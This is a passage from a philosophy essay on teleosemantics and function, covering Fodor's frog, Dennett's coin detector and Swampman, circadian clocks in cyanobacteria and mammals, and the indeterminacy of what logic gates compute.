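| An edible beetle | Error | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Error | Error | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Error | Error | Error |

Fodor argued that natural selection cannot decide between the proposals. If every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's pond were a fly, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally good for frogs. The usual reply is that a property counts only if it helped to cause the selection, as the heart's pumping did, unlike its thumping. We can make the same reply to a Kripkean sceptic who says that the heart's function might be to pump until 2100 and then stop. The date does not help to explain why hearts spread, though a determined sceptic will ask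 why we should prefer the simpler explanation.

In the frog's case, however, more than one property of the insects helped. Their appearance triggered the frog's tongue, and their nutrients fed the frog. Neander gives a longer chain, in which a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope then takes up more oxygen, so it can climb to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and none of them is a mere side effect like the thump.

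Millikan's theory implies that the frog's signal is about food, because snapping helped earlier frogs only when food was there. Critics reply that snapping also helped only when the fly carried no deadly infection and no crow was standing by. The same reasoning would make the signal about those conditions too, which is hard to believe.

Paul Pietroski made a related objection using imaginary creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see and enjoy red. Those kimu climb a hill each morning to look at the rising sun, and so they escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The state that red produces in them helped only because there were no snorf on the hill, so on Millikan's theory it is about the absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan accepts the result. She asks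 how else a tortoise could think of something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

Neander looks instead at what the visual system responds to. A frog's eye has never responded to nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. Selection did favour a response to small, dark, moving things, and on her account those are the content of the response. The kimu's state is about red for the same reason. On this view, the eye makes no mistake when it responds to a pellet, but errors are still possible. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

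Neander also has to explain why the signal is about a thing in front of the frog and not the light that reaches its eye. She says that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Peter Schulte has extended her theory by giving perceptual constancies a central role. Because of constancy, a sheet of paper looks white in both sun and shade, although the light from it changes a great deal.

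Other philosophers combine the two answers or reject the question. Nicholas Agar thinks the signal is about small, dark, moving food. David Papineau thinks there is no definite answer for an animal without separate beliefs and desires, and the lack of one doesn't trouble Dennett.

A frog's history rules out many contents, including any that had no part in feeding frogs. But it doesn't determine whether content depends on what the signal's user needs or on what the eye responds to, and we have to decide that to choose between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". Both relations exist whether or not anyone studies frogs, and each can serve in a different explanation, even if a defender of the interpreter claim could say that the theorist is choosing between them for the frog. Neander argues that vision scientists use the relation to what the eye responds to, since they hold that the visual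 system represents how an object looks before it represents anything that can't be seen. An explanation of why frogs have the signal at all, however, has to mention food.

### The coin detector in Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) uses a drinks machine to argue that the meaning of human thoughts is only as definite as their history makes it. The machine contains a device built in the United States to accept quarters, which Dennett calls a "two-bitser" after the slang for 25 cents. When the device accepts a coin, it enters a state he labels Q, which we might read as "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a slug, a worthless metal disc, puts it into the same state. Because of the physical properties of the device and the slugs, some kinds of slug may do this as reliably as quarters. Only the intentions of the people who design, own and use the device make it a quarter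 detector and not a quarter-or-slug detector.

Now somebody ships the device to Panama, where the local coin is the quarter-balboa. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck quarter-balboas from the stock used for quarters, with a different design but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal. The device accepts them just as it accepted quarters. Nothing inside it has changed, but in its new job the state means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

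Dennett considers the first balboa put into the device after its ten years of service in the United States. Nobody has reset the device's counter, so the balboa adds one to a total of 1,435,792. Dennett thinks, as Millikan does, that whether the device has mistaken the balboa for a quarter out of habit depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect balboas, it gets the first one right. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing, but once somebody notices that the device is useful and puts it to work, its later states are about balboas.

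The Panama case supports the dependence claim more strongly than a watch carried across a time zone does, because in Panama the content itself changes. The watch becomes wrong, but the position of its hands still means the same hour.

Fodor and Searle could accept all of this, because they held that artefacts have only derived intentionality, a meaning borrowed from the people who make and use them. Human thoughts, they held, have original intentionality, which is not borrowed from anything. Dennett answered with a story in which you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to sleep in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, you build a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, some of which may turn out to be against your interests. If artefacts have only derived intentionality,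 then any meaning those plans have comes from your purpose in building the robot.

But Dennett argued that people are in a similar position. Borrowing Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes, he held that natural selection built us as you built the robot, and that our thoughts get their content from what selection favoured. Selection itself represents nothing and has no foresight. He concluded that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, since a state's content could change, as the coin detector's did, without any inner sign. He also concluded that where the evidence about a state's function supports two readings equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them right.

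Dennett illustrated the second conclusion with a man called Jones, who is taken without his knowledge to a planet of schmorses. These look just like horses but belong to a different species. Dennett's opponents think that when Jones sees one, there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes he sees a horse or rightly believes he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks there need not be such a fact.

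Dennett's opponents disagree with different parts of his argument. In Kripke's book, one character finds it bizarre to suggest that people have only indirect access to whether they mean addition by "plus". This relies on how things seem from the inside, which is what Dennett is questioning. Dretske thought that the robot could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it by learning. Dennett replied that if learning can give a state a definite content, evolution can do the same over many generations, and that both processes leave some questions open.

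Fodor tried to explain what a thought is about without appealing to history. He suggested that a thought sometimes caused by cows is still about horses if cows would not cause it unless horses did, but horses would cause it even if cows did not. Dennett asked how Fodor knew that the thought was about horses and not about horses-or-things-that-look-like-them, since both readings fit the facts equally well.

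A simpler objection to the comparison with Panama is that the franchise holder is a person with intentions and natural selection is not. On its own, the coin detector shows only that content can change when an interpreter changes. Dennett's case for doing without an interpreter rests on organisms. The giant panda grips bamboo with a "thumb" that is actually an enlarged wrist bone. Nobody chose the bone for this job, but natural selection favoured pandas that gripped better. Those who think that selected functions set a standard will say that the bone acquired a new function in the process, while those who agree with Searle will say that its causes changed and that we added the word "function".

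One can also accept the lesson about history without concluding that meaning is often indefinite. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a complaint of this kind about Dennett's linking his view to W. V. Quine's thesis that the content of thought is indeterminate. It objects that the thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests and makes him needless opponents. That seems fair, because for most organs and signals one account of the selection is much better than the others, and the hard cases do not show that the easy ones lack definite answers.

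### Swampman

If content depends on history, then something with no history has no thoughts. Donald Davidson raised this possibility in 1987 as a problem for his own theory of content, which was historical but did not appeal to selection. In his example, particles collide by chance in a swamp and form Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule double of Davidson. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and starts writing philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so teleosemantics implies that his heart has no function and that his thoughts are about nothing.

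Most people find this hard to believe. Part of it is true on any theory, because Swampman cannot remember Davidson's childhood, and the house he thinks he is returning to is not his. The disputed part is whether his state on seeing a red door can be accurate.

Millikan compares the accidental double to fool's gold. In our world, complicated organs that keep their owner alive have always had a history of selection, so we learn to treat the complexity as a sign of purpose, much as a chemist treats red litmus paper as a sign of acid. An accidental double would have the complexity without the purpose. She is offering a theory of what functions are, like the theory that water is H₂O, so she does not think imaginary cases can refute it.

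Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with another accident. A storm in a junkyard assembles a perfect copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move as the tank empties. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it is not failing to do anything, though we are inclined to call it broken.

This works better for the car than for Swampman, because Swampman may be conscious. If a person's experience depends only on the present state of their brain, Swampman has the same sensation of red as Davidson would. It presumably seems to him that something in front of him is red, and that is a thought about something. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman has experiences, which many people will find even harder to believe than the original result.

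Nicholas Shea gives a less drastic answer. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes it, Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he acts, gets feedback and keeps the responses that work. On this view, learning and design can give states their content, as evolution does for frogs. This also matters for artificial neural networks, which have training instead of ancestors. But the view still implies that Swampman's first glance at the door is about nothing, even though a similar glance later is about a door.

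### Functions without ancestors

If Swampman had a heart attack, a cardiologist would treat him like anyone else. The organisational account explains this by tying a part's function to how the system maintains itself now. In a 2009 article, the philosophers Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave it three conditions, which are roughly these.

1. The part helps to maintain the system.
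2. The system in turn helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system has different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart pumps blood to the body's tissues, and those tissues keep the heart supplied with oxygen and nutrients. The heart's thumping does nothing to keep the body going, so it is not a function. The last condition excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself burning by melting wax and drawing in air but has no division of labour. Swampman's heart meets all three conditions within minutes of his appearance.

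Clouds are a harder case because they make the rain that fills the seas, and water from the seas forms new clouds. Millikan used the water cycle to show that Cummins's account gives functions to things with no purpose. A defender of the organisational account can answer that the water cycle does not build the mountains and seabeds that channel it, while a body builds its own blood vessels.

The organisational account and the selection account give different answers when a useful part is new. Elliott Sober, whom Dennett quotes, considered the case of the first Stegosaurus with cooling fins on its back. If a mutation had just produced them, selection had not yet favoured such fins. Sober was inclined to say that the fins were an adaptation for cooling in the animal's descendants but not in the first animal. On the organisational account, cooling was their function in the first animal too.

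A standard of this kind comes from what the rest of the system needs. A heart with a leaking valve falls short if it delivers less blood than the body needs, whatever its ancestors did. A heart that has stopped is a problem for this account, as it was for Cummins's, because it no longer contributes anything and so seems to have no function to fail at. Reproduction is also a problem. A Pacific salmon dies from the effort of spawning, so its eggs do nothing to maintain the fish that produced them. Supporters can say that the system extends over several generations, but explaining function by how a system persists through copies of itself begins to look like the appeal to history that the account was meant to avoid.

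Searle would ask defenders of both theories why persistence or descent should matter. Both groups reply that there is a real difference between an organ that does what keeps the system going, or what spread its type, and one that doesn't. They disagree over which of these differences biologists mean by "malfunction", and biologists may well mean each of them at different times.

### Before selection begins

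Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, questions whether teleosemantics can explain how the first representations arose. Wu accepts that natural selection does not itself involve representing anything, and does not dispute what the theory says about the content of existing representations. But Wu objects that the theory applies only to states that already have the right kind of use. The frog's signal can acquire content from its history because something in the frog uses it to guide the tongue. Wu argues that a system that uses its states as guides to the world already represents things, so explaining that use by selection presupposes it.

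Dretske's example of magnetic bacteria suggests a reply. A mutation could have left a few magnetic grains in one descendant of an ancestor that had none. The grains would turn the cell so that it swam downwards, where it would do better than its neighbours, and its offspring would inherit the grains. At this stage the magnetic pull just turns the cell, and nothing has to use it *as* a sign. Many generations later, bacteria have magnets because earlier magnets led their ancestors away from oxygen, which is enough for a selected function and, by Millikan's test, for content. The use that selection needed was a physical effect on movement, which the mutation supplied.

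Wu could answer that such a bacterium still does not represent anything in the relevant sense. Wu is asking about states whose effects depend on what they are about, and whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation and not just for an observer. A bacterium that follows a bar magnet to its death cannot detect that anything has gone wrong. If this is the objection, then the appeal to selection does not presuppose the use it was meant to explain, but the magnet example falls well short of explaining how an animal can notice and correct its mistakes. No existing theory explains thoughts about democracy, quarks or tomorrow either. Thoughts about tomorrow are especially hard to explain because tomorrow cannot have caused them.

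## Does a biological clock keep time when nobody reads it?

With living clocks, we can study timekeeping that has no maker or reader. In 1729 the French scientist Jean-Jacques d'Ortous de Mairan observed that the leaves of a mimosa plant kept opening and closing about once a day without any daily signal from outside. Biologists call such rhythms circadian, from the Latin for "about a day", and have since found them in mammals, insects, fungi and bacteria.

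A circadian rhythm has to continue in constant conditions with a period of roughly 24 hours. Light, or some other daily signal, must be able to reset it, since a clock with a 25-hour period would otherwise be 12 hours behind after 12 days. According to the University of Zurich's *Introduction to Circadian Clocks*, the period must also stay nearly the same across the temperatures at which the organism normally lives. Many chemical reactions go two or three times as fast when the temperature rises by 10°C, so a clock made of ordinary reactions might take 24 hours to complete a cycle on a cool day and only 10 on a hot one.

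Biologists recognise these clocks by the fact that they keep running in constant conditions, but that may not be what makes them useful. *Seasonal cycles select for self-sustained circadian oscillators* points out that constant environments are almost unknown on Earth, and that a rhythm that died away without a daily signal could still follow the day. Jabbur, Dani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution*, cite the view that natural selection acted on the clock's ability to synchronise with the day rather than its ability to run without a daily signal.

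### Three proteins in a test tube

The cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus*, a single-celled organism that lives by photosynthesis, has one of the best-studied clocks in biology. In 2005 Masato Nakajima, Takao Kondo and colleagues reproduced its rhythm in a test tube by mixing three of its proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, with ATP for energy. The amount of phosphate on the KaiC rose and fell about once a day, and the period stayed stable when the temperature changed. When they used KaiC from mutants with unusually fast or slow clocks, the periods in the tube were consistent with those in the living cells. The tube contained no genes, so the rhythm could not depend on genes switching on and off.

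Later experiments filled in the steps, which are roughly these.

1. KaiA attaches to KaiC and stimulates it to add phosphate groups from ATP to two places on itself, in a fixed order.
2. The added phosphate changes KaiC so that KaiB can attach to it.
3. KaiB and KaiC together capture the KaiA. Without free KaiA to stimulate it, KaiC loses its phosphate again.
4. KaiB then drops off and releases the KaiA, and the cycle starts again.

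The third step also keeps the many KaiC molecules in the tube in sync. Once most of them have captured KaiA, little KaiA is left to stimulate the others, so they start losing phosphate too. The cycle takes a day partly because KaiC is a slow enzyme, which breaks down only about 15 molecules of ATP a day.

This is an excellent mechanistic explanation because it identifies each part and what it does, and predicts what happens if an experimenter leaves one out. Without KaiB, for example, nothing captures KaiA, so KaiC stays phosphorylated and there is no rhythm.

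But if one laboratory mixes the proteins at nine in the morning and another at three in the afternoon, the two rhythms will be six hours apart, and neither will be early or late. We could use the equation for a clock's error to describe each tube's rate, but the tube has no error, because there is no time it is supposed to show. A chemist could start a tube at a known hour and sample it to tell the time, but the tube would then have an assigned function, like a stone used as a paperweight.

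The tube also contains nothing for the clock to regulate. Gliech and Holland write in *Keeping track of time*, a review of the clocks inside cells, that anything that changes predictably can in principle be a timekeeper, but that a cell also needs effectors to turn the change into a response. In the bacterium, a protein called SasA adds phosphate to another called RpaA, which switches on genes most active at dusk and represses genes most active at dawn. According to *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria* (Mendaña, Santos-Merino and colleagues, 2025), 64 per cent of the organism's genes follow the clock. The three proteins explain how the rhythm arises, but not why a cell should have it or how its phases relate to the sun.

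### Which clock wins?

Researchers have studied what the rhythm does for the cell by making bacteria with different clocks compete. In *Resonating circadian clocks enhance fitness in cyanobacteria*, Ouyang, Andersson and colleagues (1998) used the normal (wild-type) strain, whose period was about 25 hours at 30°C, and mutants with periods of about 23 and 30 hours. They grew mixtures of two strains under artificial days of different lengths, each half light and half dark, so the strains received the same total light over the experiment at every day length.

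The table shows which strain won under each cycle. It also gives the difference between each clock's own period and the length of the artificial day, which is how far the light would have to shift the clock each day to keep it in step.

| Strain's own period | 11 hours light, 11 dark | 12 hours light, 12 dark | 15 hours light, 15 dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours (mutant) | 1 hour forward: won | 1 hour back | 7 hours back |
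| 25 hours (wild type) | 3 hours forward | 1 hour forward: won | 5 hours back |
| 30 hours (mutant) | 8 hours forward | 6 hours forward | No shift: won |

A harmful side effect of the mutation would hardly explain why the same mutant lost under one cycle and won under another. Luck is also a poor explanation, because the better-matched strain won each time. Jabbur and colleagues note that if neither strain has an advantage, each one's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, which was about half.

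Scientific American's *Clocks in Bacteria II* reports that the strains grew equally fast when each had a flask to itself. The mismatch held a strain back only when it had a competitor. Vanderbilt University's *Testing the fitness of biological clocks* (2004) puts the advantage of a matching clock at 20 to 30 per cent faster growth. At 20 per cent, the faster strain would double 30 times while the slower one doubled 25 times, so two strains that started in equal numbers would reach a ratio of 32 to 1.

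The direction of the mismatch matters as well as its size. Under the 24-hour cycle, the 23-hour mutant and the wild type were each an hour out, yet the wild type won. A clock that light has to push forward each day settles into a different relation to dawn from one that light has to hold back. Jabbur and colleagues argue that natural selection acts on this relation, the phase angle. They cite hamsters with one copy of a certain mutation, which have a 22-hour clock. It locks on to a 24-hour day at the wrong phase, and the animals develop severe health problems. Hamsters with two copies have a 20-hour clock that never locks on, and they stay healthy in the laboratory. When experimenters give the 22-hour animals a 22-hour day, their health problems disappear.

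### A clock in constant light

Some biologists expected a clock to be useful even without a cycle of day and night, because it could keep incompatible processes in a cell separate in time. In 2004 Mark Woelfle, Carl Johnson and colleagues at Vanderbilt tested this by growing the wild type with mutants whose rhythms were missing or quickly faded. With 12 hours of light and 12 of dark, a strain without a working rhythm soon lost to the wild type. In constant light, the mutant did slightly better than the wild type, according to Scientific American and Vanderbilt University. Strains with different periods competed equally well in constant light, according to *Spectres of Clock Evolution*.

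The wild-type cells still had the same proteins running through the same cycle, but this cycle no longer gave them an advantage. A clock's contribution therefore depends on how well it matches the day outside, which supports the dependence claim. Someone who knew everything about the three Kai proteins but not the cells' light conditions could not predict which strain would win.

A clock can even be a burden. Mendaña and colleagues grew *Synechococcus* for two years, about 1,200 generations, under constant bright light at 41°C with plenty of carbon dioxide. The evolved strain grew six times as fast as its ancestor in these conditions. One of its mutations shortened the SasA protein and removed the rhythm of a standard clock-controlled gene. The researchers suggest that the wild type loses growing time in constant light because its clock still switches it to night-time chemistry. The lost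 rhythm explains only part of the faster growth, which also required a second mutation. But after the evolved strain had grown in moderate light, many of its cells died within an hour of darkness.

Results in animals are similar but less clear. Aikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Brain circadian clock neurons drive fitness advantages in Drosophila*, altered the clocks only in the brains of fruit flies. This helps to exclude side effects, because clock genes do many other jobs elsewhere in the body. Flies with normal rhythms had an advantage in an ordinary cycle of light and dark but not in constant light. However, Jabbur and colleagues mention fruit flies that kept their rhythms after hundreds of generations in constant conditions. That may mean the clock has uses inside the body, or that the experiment was too short. Some cave animals, though, have lost most of their daily rhythm.

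In the wild, poor timing can be fatal. Viera describes a study in which Patricia DeCoursey and colleagues destroyed the main clock in the brains of one group of chipmunks and performed similar surgery on others but left the clock intact. Over 18 months, weasels ate more of the chipmunks without the clock. These chipmunks stayed in their burrows at night like the rest, but they moved about when they should have been asleep, and the noise probably attracted the weasels.

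### Is a 30-hour clock slow?

Under a 30-hour cycle, the mutant's 30-hour clock is right and the wild type's is fast, although we would normally call the mutant's clock slow. We can say this without asking what anyone wants from the bacteria, because the match between clock and cycle affects which strain grows. The competition experiments therefore give a reason within the organism's own life for preferring one rate to another, which a pendulum alone could not provide.

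The standard for judging a biological clock is not fully settled. According to theories of selected function, the 30-hour clock has the same job as its ancestors, matching a 24-hour day, so it is faulty even in the flask where it has the advantage. The organisational account considers what the clock contributes now, so it would probably count the clock as good in that flask and bad in a pond. Neither verdict depends on anyone reading the clock, but both require more than a description of its parts.

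The experiments also measure how useful a clock is today, which is only indirect evidence of why clocks evolved. Jabbur and colleagues warn against confusing the two with the example of noses, which hold up spectacles well but did not evolve for that purpose. Still, Earth has had days and nights for as long as it has had life, so the daily cycle is a much more plausible original cause of clocks than spectacles are of noses.

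The accuracy a clock needs also depends on its job. Gliech and Holland describe a timer that stops a cell from multiplying if its last division took too long. The limit varies from cell to cell, between about 1.5 and 2.5 hours, and this seems to do little harm. A circadian clock with the same proportional variation would have a period anywhere from 18 to 30 hours and would be useless for preparing a cell for dawn.

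### Bechtel on using the time

None of this yet shows that a circadian clock represents the time of day. In *Representing Time of Day*, Bechtel (2011) argues that it does, because it belongs to a control system. A controller regulates another part of the system, which engineers call the plant, as a governor regulates a steam engine. The controller needs states that carry information about conditions that matter to the plant, and the plant has to respond to those states. If both requirements are met, Bechtel counts the controller's states as representations.

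Bechtel applies this test to the main clock in mammals, a cluster of brain cells called the suprachiasmatic nucleus, or SCN. Its proteins are unrelated to the bacterial ones. Two of them, CLOCK and BMAL1, switch on the genes for two others, PER and CRY. As PER and CRY build up, they block CLOCK and BMAL1, so the cell makes less PER and CRY. The cell gradually breaks down what remains, and after about 24 hours the cycle begins again.

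The rhythm carries information about the time of day because light resets it. Cells in the retina that contain a light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, send signals along a nerve pathway to the SCN, where light increases the activity of two of the genes for PER. Other parts of the body then use the rhythm. Destroying the SCN in rats abolishes their daily rhythms of drinking, movement and hormone release. A transplant of SCN tissue can restore the rhythm of movement. In hamsters, this works even when the donor tissue is inside a capsule that prevents nerves from growing out, so some of the signal must be chemical.

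The test excludes many other rhythms in the body, since most carry no information about any cycle outside it. It also excludes the proteins in the test tube, which have no link to the day and nothing to control. The tube and the living bacterium can therefore contain the same vehicle, a certain level of phosphate on KaiC, but it represents dusk, for example, only in the bacterium.

On this view, a clock needs a user, but an organ such as the liver can be that user. The liver responds to signals from the SCN, and it does its work at a suitable hour if the SCN is in step with the day. This differs greatly from the interpreter claim, because the liver does not judge the time or apply a standard to anything.

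Bechtel says that his account makes it unnecessary to look into a system's history. Even if a controller had arisen by chance rather than by selection, its states would still be representations. This avoids the Swampman problem but makes error harder to explain. Bechtel writes that a controller's operations carry information "when the system is functioning correctly", and an account of representation has to explain what "correctly" means. He comes closest to doing so when he says that the organs need information about the time of day to operate effectively. That sounds like the organisational account and has the same difficulties.

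### Viera on what the clock represents

Even if the SCN represents time, it might represent how long ago something happened, as an hourglass does, rather than what time it is. Viera calls the first kind of device an interval timer and the second a period timer. An interval timer needs an event to start it, such as yesterday's meal, but garden warblers that have learned to expect food at a certain hour still expect it after a day without any. Errors in timing an interval also tend to grow with its length, and animals' daily rhythms are much steadier than this would predict. Viera concludes that the SCN is a period timer and that its states represent the current time of day, as the hands of a clock do.

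Hamsters don't divide the day into hours, so the clock can't represent "five o'clock" in our sense. Viera explains what it does represent with the example of a car on a featureless road with rest stops at regular intervals. The car's only instrument is a light that turns blue, green, yellow and then red. If the car travels at the right speed, the light goes through the four colours exactly once between stops. The driver can then use "blue" for the first quarter of each stretch, though nothing on the road marks where that quarter ends. The phases of the SCN divide the day in a similar way. The animal's physiology determines the divisions, but which one the present moment falls into is a matter of fact.

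Viera defines the blue stretch as the places where the light would be blue *at the right speed*. If a "blue" place were simply any place where the light was blue, the light could never be wrong. The equivalent condition for the SCN is that the clock is healthy and has been set to local time. Under these conditions, the state of the clock guarantees the time of day, even though time itself does not act on the clock. Viera compares this to Fred Dretske's example of two televisions tuned to the same channel, where each carries information about the picture on the other although neither affects the other.

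A jet-lagged traveller's clock is in error because the conditions no longer hold, but the rest of the body responds as if they did. Someone who flies from London to Tokyo may be wide awake at three in the morning because their SCN is still in its early-evening phase. To explain why this counts as an error, Viera adds that responding to the clock's signals benefits an animal only if they carry information about the time of day. This is the kind of standard that teleosemantics takes from selected functions, so Viera's account relies on something that Bechtel's tries to avoid.

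Neither account gives an obvious answer for a bacterium in constant light. Its 25-hour clock takes it into a "night" state while the lamps are on. If that state is about darkness, it is wrong every time it occurs, but if it is about the Earth's rotation, it drifts by an hour a day and is right again after 25 days. In a pond, darkness comes once with each rotation of the Earth, so the clock's history may not show which of the two the state is about, just as the frog's history doesn't show whether its signal means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing".

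### Is an "internal clock" only a description?

Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to explain behaviour by an animal's surroundings and past, distrusted causes like these. B. F. Skinner complained in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that saying a man eats because he is hungry explains nothing if "hungry" only means that he tends to eat. The same objection applies to an internal clock. We see that a rat becomes active at the same hour every day, say that it has a clock, and then cite the clock to explain the activity, which treats a description of the behaviour as its cause.

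Sometimes the suspicion is justified. Viera mentions pelicans that turn up at the docks just as the fishing boats come in. They may only be responding to the sound of the boats, which return at the same hour every day, rather than keeping time themselves.

Rats kept in constant conditions, with no outside signal to respond to, can still learn to expect food at a particular point in their daily cycle. Over time their rhythms drift away from 24 hours, some getting shorter and some longer, and each rat's own period predicts when it will look for food. An outside signal can't explain this timing, because it would have kept all the rats on the same schedule.

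The strongest evidence comes from surgery on hamsters. Martin Ralph and colleagues took animals with periods of about 24 hours and mutants with periods of about 20, and destroyed the SCN in some of each group, which stopped their daily rhythms. When the researchers transplanted SCN tissue from fetuses of the other group, the rhythms returned with the donor's period. The tissue changed the animals' behaviour, so the clock can't be a mere redescription of that behaviour. The same is true of the Kai proteins, which keep up their rhythm in a tube where there is no behaviour to redescribe.

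The behaviourists' suspicion still had some value, because "the internal clock" turned out to be a poor description of what is inside. Single cells from the SCN of rats have periods ranging from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, and they produce a steady rhythm only when they are connected. The liver, lungs and other organs have their own clocks. Changing an animal's mealtimes can shift the clock in its liver without shifting the one in its brain. Bechtel observes that scientists often start by assuming that one part is responsible for one activity, and usually have to refine the idea later.

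A critic could accept the mechanism and still ask what we add by saying that it represents the time. Viera admits that the causal story would be the same if the signals to the organs meant nothing. A reviewer of Viera's article suggested that the SCN might only issue "go" commands, like a conductor who signals to the players when to start. Bechtel's account suggests an answer. If the organs need information about the time of day to work effectively, the commands are useful only if they come at the right time, so an explanation of how the SCN regulates the body has to mention the time of day as well as the chemistry.

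The competition experiments support this answer up to a point, since they show that the bacteria benefit when their clocks match the day. But benefiting from a match is not enough for representation. A hare's white coat helps it hide only if it matches the snow, and few people would say that the coat is about snow. Bechtel can answer that nothing in the hare uses the coat's colour to control what the hare does next, whereas the bacterium switches on different genes at different phases of its clock.

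## Do a computer's physical states settle what it computes?

Nobody designed the bacterium's clock, so biologists had to work out what it is for from its effects. Engineers do design computers, and they can say what each part of a chip does at any voltage, but knowing all this may not settle what the chip is computing. Kripke's sceptic argued that it doesn't in the case of an adding machine, but relied on sums too large for anyone to have tried and on the possibility that the machine was broken. Two very simple devices raise a similar problem even though they work perfectly and we can list everything they do.

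### One gate, two names

Computer chips consist largely of logic gates, small circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To say what the gate computes, we have to replace the voltages with 1s and 0s, which we can do in two ways.

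| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high means 1, this is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is no fact about which of the two it computes. They credit the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz with a very similar example from about 1950.

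The choice between AND and OR can look like only a choice of words. Suppose the gate controls a factory press with two safety guards. A high input means that a guard is closed, and a high output lets the press run. Calling the gate AND means that the press runs if both guards are closed, and calling it OR means that the press stops if either guard is open, which is the same instruction.

Some circuits compute the same function whether we read high as 1 or as 0. An inverter turns high into low and low into high, so it is a NOT gate on both readings. Logicians call a function self-dual if exchanging 1 and 0 throughout leaves it unchanged. Of the 16 possible functions from two inputs to one output, only four are self-dual, and each of those ignores one of its inputs. With five inputs, one in every 65,536 functions is self-dual.

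But engineers don't choose functions at random, and one of the most useful circuits, the full adder, is self-dual. It adds two binary digits and a digit carried from the previous column. If we chain four full adders, put a low voltage on the first carry wire and read high as 1, the chain adds binary numbers of up to four digits. For example, it adds 3 and 5 (0011 + 0101) to get 8 (01000, counting the final carry). If we exchange 1 and 0, the same voltages represent inputs of 12 and 10 (1100 and 1010) and an output of 23 (10111). The answer is always one too high, because the low voltage that meant "nothing to carry" now means "carry one". Someone who wants sums therefore has a good reason to read high as 1, but the reason depends on that purpose.

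The problem extends beyond 1s and 0s. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, point out that an adding device is also a multiplying device if we read each number *x* as 2ˣ, so that 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 8 × 16 = 128. Slide rules worked this way. The user added two lengths by sliding one scale along another, but the makers had marked the scales so that the total length showed the product.

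### A device with three ranges

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives an example that is harder to dismiss as a matter of wording. A device's voltages fall into three ranges: high (7 to 10 volts), medium (4 to 6) and low (0 to 3). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. To read the voltages as 1s and 0s, we have to group two of the ranges together. The table omits combinations that differ only in the order of the inputs.

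| Inputs | Output | Low and medium mean 0, high means 1 | Low means 0, medium and high mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Grouping the lower two ranges makes the device an AND gate, and grouping the upper two makes it an OR gate. High means 1 and low means 0 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels. When one input is high and the other low, the inputs are 1 and 0 under both groupings, but the output is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. So unlike the two readings of the press, these can't be the same instruction in different words.

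Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this functional indeterminacy, because it concerns which physical states count as the same state of the computation. The two-range gate shows what they call interpretative indeterminacy, where the grouping is settled but what each group represents is not. The three-range device has both kinds, because after choosing a grouping we could still swap which group represents 1 and which represents 0.

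Knowing that a device is an AND gate may not settle what it computes. In another of Shagrir's devices, the output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and otherwise medium. This is an AND gate whether medium is grouped with low as 0 or with high as 1. But when both inputs are medium, the device takes 0 and 0 and gives 0 under the first grouping, and takes 1 and 1 and gives 1 under the second.

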